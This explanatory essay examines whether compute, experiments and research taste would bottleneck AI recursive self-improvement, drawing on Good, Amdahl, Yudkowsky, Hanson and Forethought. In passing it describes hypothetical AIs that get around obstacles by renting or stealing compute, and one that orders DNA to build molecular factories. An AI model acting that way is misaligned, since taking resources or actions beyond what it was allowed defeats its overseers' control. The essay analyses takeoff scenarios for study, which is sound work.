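# Whether AI systems that become more generally capable can break research bottlenecks during recursive self-improvement

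## What is recursive self-improvement, and what is a bottleneck in it?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If each generation speeds up the work on the next, progress in AI could become very fast. The speed depends a good deal on what the work needs besides intelligence.

The idea of recursive self-improvement is decades older than the technology. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, I. J. Good (1959) said that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The widely quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued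 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that humans would never need to invent anything again. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

Most of Good's argument is hard to fault. By definition, a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats everyone at designing machines. The weak point is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the argument needs the design step to repeat, with each machine building the next, which Good left implicit. He also didn't say how fast the machines would improve. A machine could be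 a better designer than anyone alive and still need ten years to produce a slightly better successor if it had to wait for experiments or factories.

Writers define "recursive self-improvement" differently. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Forethought, a research organisation, also includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work, and cases in which the gains soon fade. The broad sense suits the study of bottlenecks better, since a bottleneck can appear long before AI can do the work without humans. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process accelerates and takes AI far beyond human ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work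 at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes it as years of progress compressed into months or less.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could feed back into its own development, through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months. A new chip technology takes many months to reach the market in quantity, and a new factory takes years. The potential speed of software progress explains the interest in a software intelligence explosion, which better algorithms, data and training methods would drive without any increase in the stock of chips. A bottleneck also looks most likely on this route, because one of the inputs is fixed by definition.

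### One cycle of AI research

A cycle starts with an idea, such as a change to a model's architecture or a new mixture of training data. Coming up with the idea takes cognitive labour, which is the thinking that humans or AI systems do in research. It also takes research taste, which is skill in choosing the questions and experiments worth pursuing. The next step, writing the code, is also nearly all cognitive labour.

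Researchers next test the change by training small models with and without it and comparing them. They can't get the result by thinking alone. The experiment takes time, data, and research compute (computing power used for experiments and trial models rather than for serving customers). Small trials may also mislead, since a change that helps a small model sometimes does little for a large one, and vice versa.

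Changes that survive go into a full training run, the most expensive step, which uses a great deal of computing power and data. For frontier models, this run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, though nobody knows how much improvement this can bring. People and other AI systems then test the new model, work out what went wrong and decide what to try next. A computer can check many answers at once in mathematics or programming, but checking an answer in biology may require a laboratory experiment, which adds cost and delay. Developers then use the finished model to help with further AI research, and the cycle repeats.

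AI researchers also need chips to run, so when the number of chips is fixed, using more of them to run AI researchers leaves fewer for experiments.

The time each step takes changes as tools improve. The researchers interviewed in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* said that forming a hypothesis was quick and implementing it was slow. Coding agents have since reversed this at some companies. Anthropic now says that writing the code and running the experiment take almost no human time, though they still use computing power. The division into five steps is also coarse. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, and any one of them could turn out to be the bottleneck.

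In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. They also run experiments, and sometimes design them, to meet goals that people have set. People still choose most of the problems, decide which results to trust, and step in when the systems get stuck.

### Bottlenecks, diminishing returns and ceilings

Discussions of what might slow AI research tend to run together three different things.

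A bottleneck is the input or task that currently limits progress, so that adding more of anything else helps little. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to suppose that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, replaced each employee, giving 900 times the cognitive labour. The researchers expected that computing power for experiments would then limit progress. If they are right, doubling the labour again would achieve little, while doubling the number of chips might achieve a lot.

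Diminishing returns are another matter. Here no single input need be short. Each improvement simply costs more research than the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists of innovation write this as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ captures how much extra labour adds. When humans do the research, E grows slowly and a positive β drags on progress. Once AI systems do all of it, better software means more or better AI researchers, so E rises along with A. If it rises in proportion, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up when λ is larger than β, in other words when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and it fades when r is below 1.

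So an explosion can happen even if ideas get steadily harder to find. Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from earlier estimates. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half.

There are reasons to doubt that calculation. The estimates behind it put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, but in two of the three the range of uncertainty extends below 1. The equation also leaves out bottlenecks in computing power and data. And the historical data come from years when computing power grew quickly alongside the number of researchers. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. A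 growing supply can thus hide a bottleneck and make the returns to research look higher than they are.

A ceiling is the point at which no improvement is left to find. One must exist because computation has physical limits, and r must fall below 1 before progress reaches it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software alone could deliver the equivalent of about ten trillion times more computing power before it reached effective physical limits, which they equate with roughly four more jumps the size of the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. The figure is very rough, and Chan and colleagues say only that the distance to the ceiling is uncertain. But even if the estimate is a million times too high, the ceiling is unlikely to be what limits progress over the next few generations of models.

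A stall, in which progress slows sharply without ending for good, can look the same on a graph as falling returns or a true ceiling, because the curve flattens in each case. Anthropic's sketch of how the trend might end combines falling returns to scale, a lack of research judgement that more training might never supply, and a shortage of chips and electricity in a single scenario, though these would play out differently. A shortage of chips lasts until someone builds more or learns to manage with fewer, so it may produce a stall. Missing judgement might also be overcome, but perhaps only through a new idea that nobody can schedule. Falling returns set in gradually, and more effort can offset them for a while, but nothing can overcome a true ceiling.

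### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

The standard way to reason about bottlenecks comes from a 1960s dispute over computer design. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against engineers who thought that single processors had reached their limits and that the future lay in linking many of them. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs were for housekeeping, such as moving data, which apparently had to be done in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. So however many processors shared the remaining work, the whole program could run only five to seven times faster than it would in sequence.

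His paper contained no equation. Later writers supplied one, and it now carries his name as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other 10. The project now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, which limits the speedup to ten times. If only 2 days' worth of work couldn't be sped up, the limit would be 50 times.

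| Share of the work left untouched | Overall speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 9.6 | 66.9 | 200 |

If AI doesn't speed up 10% of the work, raising its speed on the rest from tenfold to a hundredfold does not even double the overall pace. The share that AI doesn't speed up matters more as the rest gets faster. Cutting that share from 2% to 0.5% raises the overall pace only a little when AI is ten times faster, but a great deal when its speed has no limit. In the 19-day project, the work that AI doesn't speed up takes more than half the time, up from a tenth before AI sped up the rest.

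Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce so much code with Claude's help that human review has become a bottleneck. The company also has Claude check every proposed change to reduce the share of the work that AI has not sped up, but it does not claim that this has solved the problem.

The shares in the formula are shares of time, so a system that writes nine-tenths of the code does not necessarily speed up nine-tenths of the research. The formula also assumes that the job stays fixed and people keep doing it the same way. Researchers who could produce code quickly but had few chips would change how they work, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and the formula would then underestimate the speedup. It can also overestimate the speedup, because the work that AI hasn't sped up may grow, as it does when faster coding leaves more code to review.

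Engineers had overcome one obstacle after another in computer design, and Amdahl expected them to continue, so he did not treat the sequential part as permanent. He said of the past obstacles, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Engineers kept overcoming them for nearly four decades, but in the mid-2000s the gains in single-processor speed began to run out, and manufacturers turned to the multiprocessor designs he had argued against.

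People who expect an intelligence explosion are assuming that AI research will look more like those four decades than like what came after. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued that an intelligent system would actively look for ways around whatever held it back. A more general system could plausibly take over code review, and later the choice of problems. Computing power and elapsed time are harder cases because they aren't tasks, so a more capable system could only find ways to need less of them. The outcome therefore depends on whether, and how soon, AI systems shrink the untouched part of the research as they become more general. Shrinking it from 10% to 2% would raise the limit on the overall speedup fivefold, but if that takes ten years, AI research will spend those years below the old limit.

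## Why did Yudkowsky expect a smart AI to get around bottlenecks?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) began his argument that a bottleneck would not hold back a smart AI for long by describing the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Such a reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k down while the team built the pile. When they pulled a rod out far enough, k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down.

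Yudkowsky let k stand for the return on improving an AI, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compared this to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. If someone pushes a cadmium rod into the pile, the uranium bricks don't push it back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs less. A rational agency, a term he used for both single AIs and well-coordinated groups, does try to get over or around obstacles. An AI short of computing power might rewrite its code to need less, rent more or, depending on its goals, steal some. Economists routinely assume that firms behave this way, so he thought the growth of a self-improving AI was closer to a problem in economics than to one in physics.

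Yudkowsky asked how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible and nobody was deliberately stopping it.

### The argument in numbered premises

The parts of the argument are scattered through the paper, in the introduction, a footnote and a section on the speed of thought. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. A rational agency compares the ways in which it could improve and invests where it expects the highest return.
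2. When it can reinvest its gains, the best investment is the one that multiplies its resources most per unit of time.
3. If one input holds everything else back, relieving that shortage brings the highest return, so investment moves there.
4. The agency will try to get around any obstacle unless its own preferences forbid it.
5. An AI could make large gains quickly by rewriting its code and by using computing power that it already has or can rent.
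6. By the time those gains run out, the AI will be capable enough to find a quick way around slower obstacles, such as the need to build factories.
7. So a bottleneck may slow such an AI, but probably not for long by the calendar.

The first four premises describe a sensible investor, and a well-run chip company would satisfy them about as well as an AI would. The argument depends mostly on premises 5 and 6, which are claims about what is possible in the world.

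Yudkowsky drew on chess and human evolution to support premise 5. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a chess rating of about 2,700 and ran 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary computer that ran about a fifth as many operations per second. Better programs clearly made up for a good deal of hardware, but the comparison overstates how much, because the count leaves out Deep Blue's custom chess chips.

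The evidence from evolution is less direct. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If the returns to extra thinking had fallen sharply, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This suggests that better mental "software" made a larger brain worth the extra energy. But evolution tested every change on living animals over a huge number of generations, so we can't infer from it how far an AI would get with a fixed number of experiments.

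### Why code comes before chip factories

Premise 2 comes from a footnote in which Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. The first sounds much better. But there are 8,760 hours in a year, and an AI that gained 0.1% every hour and reinvested it would multiply its starting level by

1.001^8760 ≈ 6,300

It would overtake the 100-fold investment after about 192 days. On this reasoning, an AI would rewrite its own code first. Renting more processors falls in between, and it also makes each later code improvement worth more. Building a chip factory comes last because it takes years. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion to wait for the next generation of chips if it had any alternative.

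The arithmetic holds only if the hourly gains continue. If they stopped after three months, the AI would be about nine times better than when it started, and the slow investment would yield far more. Yudkowsky accepted that improvements from changing the code would eventually reach a limit. His rule covers where an AI should start, but not how far it can improve before it needs the factory.

An AI may not be able to improve every hour. If each change to a model took a week to test, the AI would need a gain of about 18% per test to keep up the same pace. It could test many changes at once only if it had enough chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that sceptics in the more recent debate emphasise this limit, arguing that ideas must eventually be tested in experiments that use a lot of computing power.

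### What if the instruments are slow?

A fast-thinking AI may still have to wait for telescopes, laboratories and robot arms. Yudkowsky worked through several rounds of arguments for and against this objection.

Yudkowsky began by granting that instruments have improved more slowly than computers. Particle physicists, for example, have to wait for accelerators. If all astronomers suddenly thought twice as fast, he wrote, they might still be held back by limited telescope time. In theoretical mathematics, by contrast, little besides the speed of thought limits progress.

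Yudkowsky replied that nobody has yet had much reason to build faster instruments. Human brains can't run faster, so in most fields a quicker instrument would sit idle until the researcher was ready. If thinking became fast and abundant, the instruments would be the limiting factor, and people would invest in speeding them up. He argued that thinking is usually the scarcer input today because most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. Nobody would shut down a particle accelerator overnight, since time on the machine is what limits that research.

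By that test, AI research looks much like particle physics. A three-month training run keeps going when the researchers go home. The researchers Forethought questioned also expected computing power to become the limit once labour was plentiful. Yudkowsky's reply may hold for many laboratory sciences but apply less well to the research that an intelligence explosion would depend on.

He then conceded that moving investment to the limiting factor does not guarantee fast progress. A different footnote in the paper, about the evolution of brains, has an example that shows why. Suppose every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, the third takes three, and so on. Nine meals then take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 in all. Now suppose that a magical factory makes the buns without any work.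 All 54 units can go into hot dogs, the limiting factor, but ten hot dogs would take 55, so there are still only nine meals.

Building an instrument also takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. Yudkowsky compared this delay to the "delayed neutrons" in Fermi's pile. About 0.6% of the neutrons in such a reaction come out late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died away. Because the reaction needed these late neutrons to grow, it doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

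The disagreement is largely about whether the quick improvements available to an AI are enough to sustain growth by themselves. If they are, the slow ones hardly matter, but if they fall even slightly short, the slow ones limit how fast growth can go, much as the part of a task that isn't sped up limits the overall speedup in Amdahl's law.

Yudkowsky's last reply was that an AI might need fewer new observations than people assume. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might take a while to build advanced tools, but a modern one would start with protein synthesis, very fast cameras and vast amounts of existing data. He pictured a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, studying every scrap of data as a codebreaker would and planning the quickest route to better tools. Such an AI might wait a very long time by its own clock while little time passed outside.

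He also mentioned results in computer science that pose a difficulty for this view. They suggest that a learner who can ask its own questions may learn at a fundamentally different rate from one that only sees answers to questions someone else chose. He still thought humans were so wasteful with evidence that a great deal was left to learn from it. That may be right, but he had no measurement of how much, and premise 6 depends on the amount.

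### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008, later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another until it can take over the world economy. He agreed that tools sometimes improve one another in a burst, but wrote that such bursts usually run out quickly and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

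Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He understood where computing was going long before most people did. But his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use it.

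If progress works that way, an AI would usually face thousands of small obstacles, not a single big one with a clever way around it. Getting past any one of the small obstacles would gain it very little.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the work of improving them. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor could use its output to make further progress. A mouse may save a programmer some time, but it doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas an AI could improve the thing that does the thinking. Hanson wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by "recursivity", and he didn't see why earlier successes should help an AI more than they help a team of people with good tools.

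Hanson had looked at four earlier jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and projected a new era in which the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky objected that human brains of roughly constant design had produced all the technological growth on record, so the past trend should stop holding once the researchers themselves start to get faster and smarter.

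In the paper, Yudkowsky also addressed the objection that researchers take the easy gains first, though he didn't attribute it to Hanson. In its strong form, the objection is that exponentially more effort produces only steady gains, so self-improvement soon fizzles out. Yudkowsky replied that history shows no single law of this kind. Exponentially more computing power did bring only steady gains in chess ratings, but the chip industry got exponentially better products from its growing spending. He also saw no reason why improving minds should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that self-improvement must fizzle, but it doesn't establish that the returns are high enough for an explosion.

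Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead or gains would spread through a whole economy of AIs. Yudkowsky thought large enough returns would favour a single project, because it could use a discovery before anyone else found it. He admitted that the fast progress of open-source chess programs, whose makers share improvements, had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. The answer matters a lot for who ends up with power but less for bottlenecks, since an economy of AIs that traded ideas might get around an obstacle as well as a single AI could.

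Hanson (2023) kept to his view in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, arguing that it is rare for an advance to come in one big lump, for an advance to improve abilities across the board, or for a powerful technology to stay secret within one project, and rarer still for all three to happen together. He put the chance of the scenario he was discussing at much less than 1%. But that scenario also includes the AI's goals changing radically without its owners noticing, so the figure is not an estimate of whether an AI could get past a bottleneck. According to a LessWrong post, *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, the main disagreement is over lumpiness. Hanson regards it as an assumption that the history of technology doesn't support, while Yudkowsky claims to derive it from general principles.

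Hanson's most damaging objection seems to be his point about small insights, but the Engelbart case can't settle it because Engelbart's tools couldn't produce insights themselves. An AI that could do research and run in many copies might supply many of the small insights itself.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's list of limits

Two years before Yudkowsky's paper, Anders Sandberg, who studies the future of technology, asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, gathering evidence, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), both AI researchers, went through the list in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* and rejected every item as a lasting obstacle. They assumed an AI with human-level intelligence that could understand and improve its own design.

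Their most interesting argument is about experiments. They observed that companies complain about good researchers being scarce and expensive, not about nature being too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of talent and experimental speed at the same time. More researchers would presumably find faster ways to experiment. For example, a clever enough AI might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, because some small experiment could give it the same information sooner.

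The coincidence argument gives a good reason to think that experiments could go faster than they do, but it doesn't show how much faster. A second limit might lie just beyond the first, and Loosemore and Goertzel wanted an AI to reach 100 to 1,000 times the human level. They recognised that some experiments might be impossible to speed up, however intelligent the AI. When they imagined a thousand years of science being done in one year, they assumed that the speed of physical experiments would not prevent it.

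Several of their other answers depend on hardware. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could run on faster chips. If the first such AI needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, but hardware would get cheaper and the explosion would follow later. Bandwidth and the speed of light would not matter early on, because signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could run the same kind of process about a thousand times faster. These answers may work in the long run, but faster or cheaper hardware isn't available in a software intelligence explosion.

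They also thought that even a climb that took a century would count as an explosion of sorts, so someone could accept nearly everything they wrote and still expect AI research to stall for decades along the way.

### Does a way around exist?

Even an AI that wants to get past a bottleneck can do so only if a workaround exists, the AI can find it, and building it is fairly quick.

The chip industry shows that a way around a bottleneck can work well for one purpose and hardly at all for another, and Yudkowsky's paper has most of the facts. Intel, a rational agency by his definition, had a strong incentive to make single processors faster and was spending around 17% of its sales on research and development. It still couldn't prevent gains in speed from slowing in the mid-2000s. The industry's turn to multiprocessor chips was only a partial solution, because they help only with work that programmers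 can divide up. Training neural networks divides up very well, so these chips became far more useful to AI than people running ordinary programs might have guessed.

Even when an AI can get around a bottleneck, the resources needed to do so can limit its progress. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Nick Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion, considers an AI that must find and acquire more hardware and data to improve. If these get harder to obtain as the AI grows, its progress slows even though it always chooses the best available option.

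### The protein test

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, which is specific enough to check, an AI improves its own code until it can predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had trouble predicting those shapes for decades. The AI then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised results within 72 hours, and uses the proteins they make to build molecular factories, which build much faster processors. Yudkowsky called structure prediction a threshold and wrote that if thought alone could solve it, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter".

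In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who worked on designing new proteins by computer. Biologists use these tools widely, but nearly six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has built the molecular factories.

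Part of Yudkowsky's forecast was right. In 2013, some of the best work on protein structure came from volunteers guessing at shapes in an online game called Foldit, and he took that as a sign that algorithms could get much better. They did, and AlphaFold also supports his claim that a better method can get much more out of existing data, because it learned from a public archive of known structures. But laboratories had taken about half a century to fill that archive, so much of AlphaFold's shortcut depended on slow experiments that had already been done.

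The idea that structure prediction was the main obstacle turned out to be wrong. Someone who knows a protein's shape still has to design a protein that does a particular job, get many such parts to work together, and make and test them. Solving structure prediction left these other problems as the bottleneck, and some of them require laboratory work.

A defender can say that AlphaFold is a narrow tool that predicts protein structures on request. It doesn't decide to build a molecular factory, order the DNA, study the failures and try again. Yudkowsky was describing an AI already far better than people at solving problems in general, for which protein folding was one achievement among many. He also mentioned other routes, such as using atomic-force microscopes to build small structures. On this reading, the lack of such nanotechnology isn't evidence against him, because the kind of AI he had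 in mind has never had the chance to try.

The defence is partly fair, but biologists and drug companies are general agents with strong incentives, and they have had AlphaFold for years. They may be too slow or not clever enough, but their experience still shows how easily an outsider to a field can mistake one of several obstacles for the last one. It should also lower confidence in any forecast in which a single breakthrough quickly leads to new hardware.

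Yudkowsky argued that a smarter agent would find a way around a bottleneck even if no human had thought of one, because it would look specifically for useful possibilities that people had missed. He was uneasy about this argument because people can always make it, whatever the facts are. He didn't know how people in a world without such hidden routes could discover that there were none. He meant the rest of his case to stand without this argument.

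Premise 6 therefore depends on timing, because the AI has to become clever enough to find the next way around a bottleneck before the gains from rewriting its code run out. Yudkowsky thought that most self-improving systems would either manage this or get stuck, which he called "bottleneck or breakthrough", and that those that got stuck would need outside help.

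## Could progress stall at a hard problem and then resume?

Long before his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to get stuck along the way. On a mailing list in September 1998, Hanson asked him why an AI improving its own design should keep finding big, easy improvements. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that its progress would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". The AI would improve quickly, get stuck, and improve quickly again after the next breakthrough. He expected slow improvement only when people stepped in or added computing power.

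His reason was that each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to reach the next gain or it doesn't. He thought history showed the same pattern. He saw human evolution as long stable periods broken by sudden leaps, such as the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. He saw AI research as a few big wins among many failures, with the wins including neural networks and EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. He made an exception for fields such as speech recognition, where he thought researchers sometimes had the right principles but too little computing power, so progress was slow. He said he wasn't certain of any of this, and he expected people to spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before the main breakthrough came.

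A list of big wins can make progress look more sudden than it was. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo seemed like a sudden leap when it beat one of the world's best players in 2016, but earlier game-playing programs had already used its main methods, including self-play and tree search. DeepMind found that combining them worked extremely well. AI progress since 1998 has also come with many more researchers and far more computing power. Most of it therefore falls under Yudkowsky's exception and is weak evidence about what an AI would do without those increases.

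### Is steady progress unstable?

Suppose an AI's first improvement is worth 1 unit, and each improvement leads to another worth k times as much. The improvements stay the same size only if k is exactly 1. If k is 0.9, they shrink, and their total never exceeds 10 units. If k is 1.1, they grow, and the fifty-first is worth about 117 units.

The wiki entry *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a process that feeds back into itself should either peter out or take off, and that anything in between would require an "exactly right law of diminishing returns". By 2013, Yudkowsky allowed for AIs that made slow but significant progress by themselves. He thought this middle ground was probably narrow, and that any AI in it would be moving towards an explosion, because an AI that is improving also gets better at improving itself.

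That last step assumes that the AI's ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Yudkowsky's main argument for this was that evolution improved our ancestors' brains with no sign that each step took far longer than the one before.

Steady progress could also last longer than the algebra suggests. With k at 0.98, the eleventh improvement is still worth 0.82 units, and with k at 1.02 it is worth 1.22. If an AI completed a round every hour, progress would clearly speed up or fade within a week. But if each round takes three months, about as long as training a leading model, ten rounds take two and a half years, and progress would look fairly steady throughout. Forethought thinks the time per round probably can't fall below some minimum. Fully automated research might then settle into steady exponential growth, much faster than today's, until it came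 near a ceiling.

An outside input can also hold progress steady. If research depended on new chips, and their supply grew by a fixed percentage each year, AI systems that thought faster would mostly end up waiting for hardware.

Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody could calculate the path in advance, because real life would include "discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights" and feedback would magnify even small irregularities. In *hard takeoff*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why he didn't conclude that he had no idea what would happen. The objection is only partly right, because someone can know that a pencil balanced on its point will fall without knowing which way. But the staged picture doesn't rule out an AI that goes through many bursts and stalls yet improves at a modest average pace over ten years.

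### How capable must an AI be to start?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion began with a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity, but Yudkowsky thought the explosion could start much earlier. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or abstract thought, though by one estimate it took between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. An AI might make up for being less clever than a computer scientist by trying many more changes, or for trying far fewer changes than evolution did by choosing them better. It could also use each improvement immediately to help make the next one, whereas *Homo erectus* couldn't work on the next change to its own DNA.

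He also took seriously the possibility that AI might contribute little to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people can, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Until then, human researchers would have to supply the improvements. At the other extreme, he thought that a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, able to explore many ideas in parallel, would start an intelligence explosion if anything could. He guessed, though he called this very uncertain, that the threshold for starting one lay well below this level but far above that of a program that only optimises code.

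The AI systems of late 2026 are somewhere in that range, since they contribute far more than mice would but still depend on people when they get stuck.

A future AI could start an intelligence explosion even though none has so far. Yudkowsky pointed to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a starting estimate when we know almost nothing except how often something has failed. If researchers have built n new kinds of AI and none has started an explosion, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1/(n + 2). After eight failures, that chance is 10%, but the chance that at least one of the next nine succeeds is 50%. The rule ignores everything else people know about AI, and nobody can say what counts as one new kind, so these percentages only illustrate how small chances can add up over repeated attempts.

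In a 2023 online argument about an interview with Yudkowsky, a sceptic expected a first burst of improvement to last only until the next bottleneck, which might be computing power, money and robots, or the difficulty of the training tasks. An AI that has solved all of its training tasks gets no further signal about how to improve. Yudkowsky's defender agreed that there would be limits, but argued that even if the AI hit one after only five rounds of improvement, those rounds might equal several years of human research, and the improved AI could then work on that limit. If its training tasks had become too easy, it could write harder ones, as human engineers already do.

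The sceptic accepted that intelligence could gradually reduce these limits, but expected it to take time. The defender suggested ten years as a safe estimate, because a chip factory takes only about three years to build but people have to decide to build it first. They still disagreed about the training tasks. The sceptic thought an AI could not become much more capable than the people who wrote the tests that scored it. Writing harder tasks solves only part of that problem, because something also has to mark the answers.

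### How long would a stall last?

The length of a stall depends on how much more capability the AI needs to solve the problem and how fast it still improves in the meantime. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI's capability normally rises by 1 unit a month. At level 10 it reaches a problem that it can't solve until level 12. Until then, the problem slows its improvement to a fifth of the normal rate. Gaining those 2 units takes ten months instead of two, so the AI loses eight months.

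In general,

T = G / (f × v + h)

where T is the time the AI spends on the challenge, G is the gap in capability it has to close, v is its normal speed, f is the fraction of that speed it keeps, and h is what outside help adds each month. The time lost is T − G/v.

| Speed the AI keeps | Outside help (units a month) | Months on the challenge | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0 | 10 | 8 |
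| One twentieth | 0 | 40 | 38 |
| None | 0 | Progress never resumes | No limit |
| None | 0.1 | 20 | 18 |
| One twentieth | 0.1 | 13.3 | 11.3 |

Outside help matters most when the AI can make little progress on its own. An extra 0.1 units a month would shorten the ten-month stall by only about three months, but it would let an AI move past level 10 when it would otherwise stay there forever.

Feedback makes little difference during the stall. Suppose the AI normally improves at a monthly rate equal to a tenth of its current level, so that it speeds up as it improves. Getting from level 10 to level 12 would take about 1.8 months without the challenge, and 9.1 months at a fifth of the speed. The AI gains little speed along the way, since at level 12 it improves only 20% faster than at level 10. After the stall, it continues along the same curve as before, about seven months late.

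Forethought gives the general form of this calculation. If f(A) is the speed of improvement at capability level A, the time needed to get from level A₀ to level A₁ is

t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

Recursive self-improvement can slow down at a hard problem and still continue, though the slowdown delays all later progress. It ends if improvement stops completely at any level of capability.

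The most important condition for progress to resume is that the particular ability needed for the challenge keeps growing while the challenge lasts. Treating capability as one number hides this condition. An AI might write code faster every month and score higher on most tests without getting better at choosing experiments. If its choice of experiments is what holds it back, it is still at level 10 in the ability the challenge requires.

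Progress could easily stall at a hard problem and then resume. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forethought points out that without such a check, performance might stop improving even with unlimited computing power. An AI could therefore become far more efficient while its research taste stayed about the same.

Nobody would know in advance that level 12 was enough. If the challenge required level 20, an AI working at a fifth of its normal speed would need 50 months. The two cases would look the same for the first ten months.

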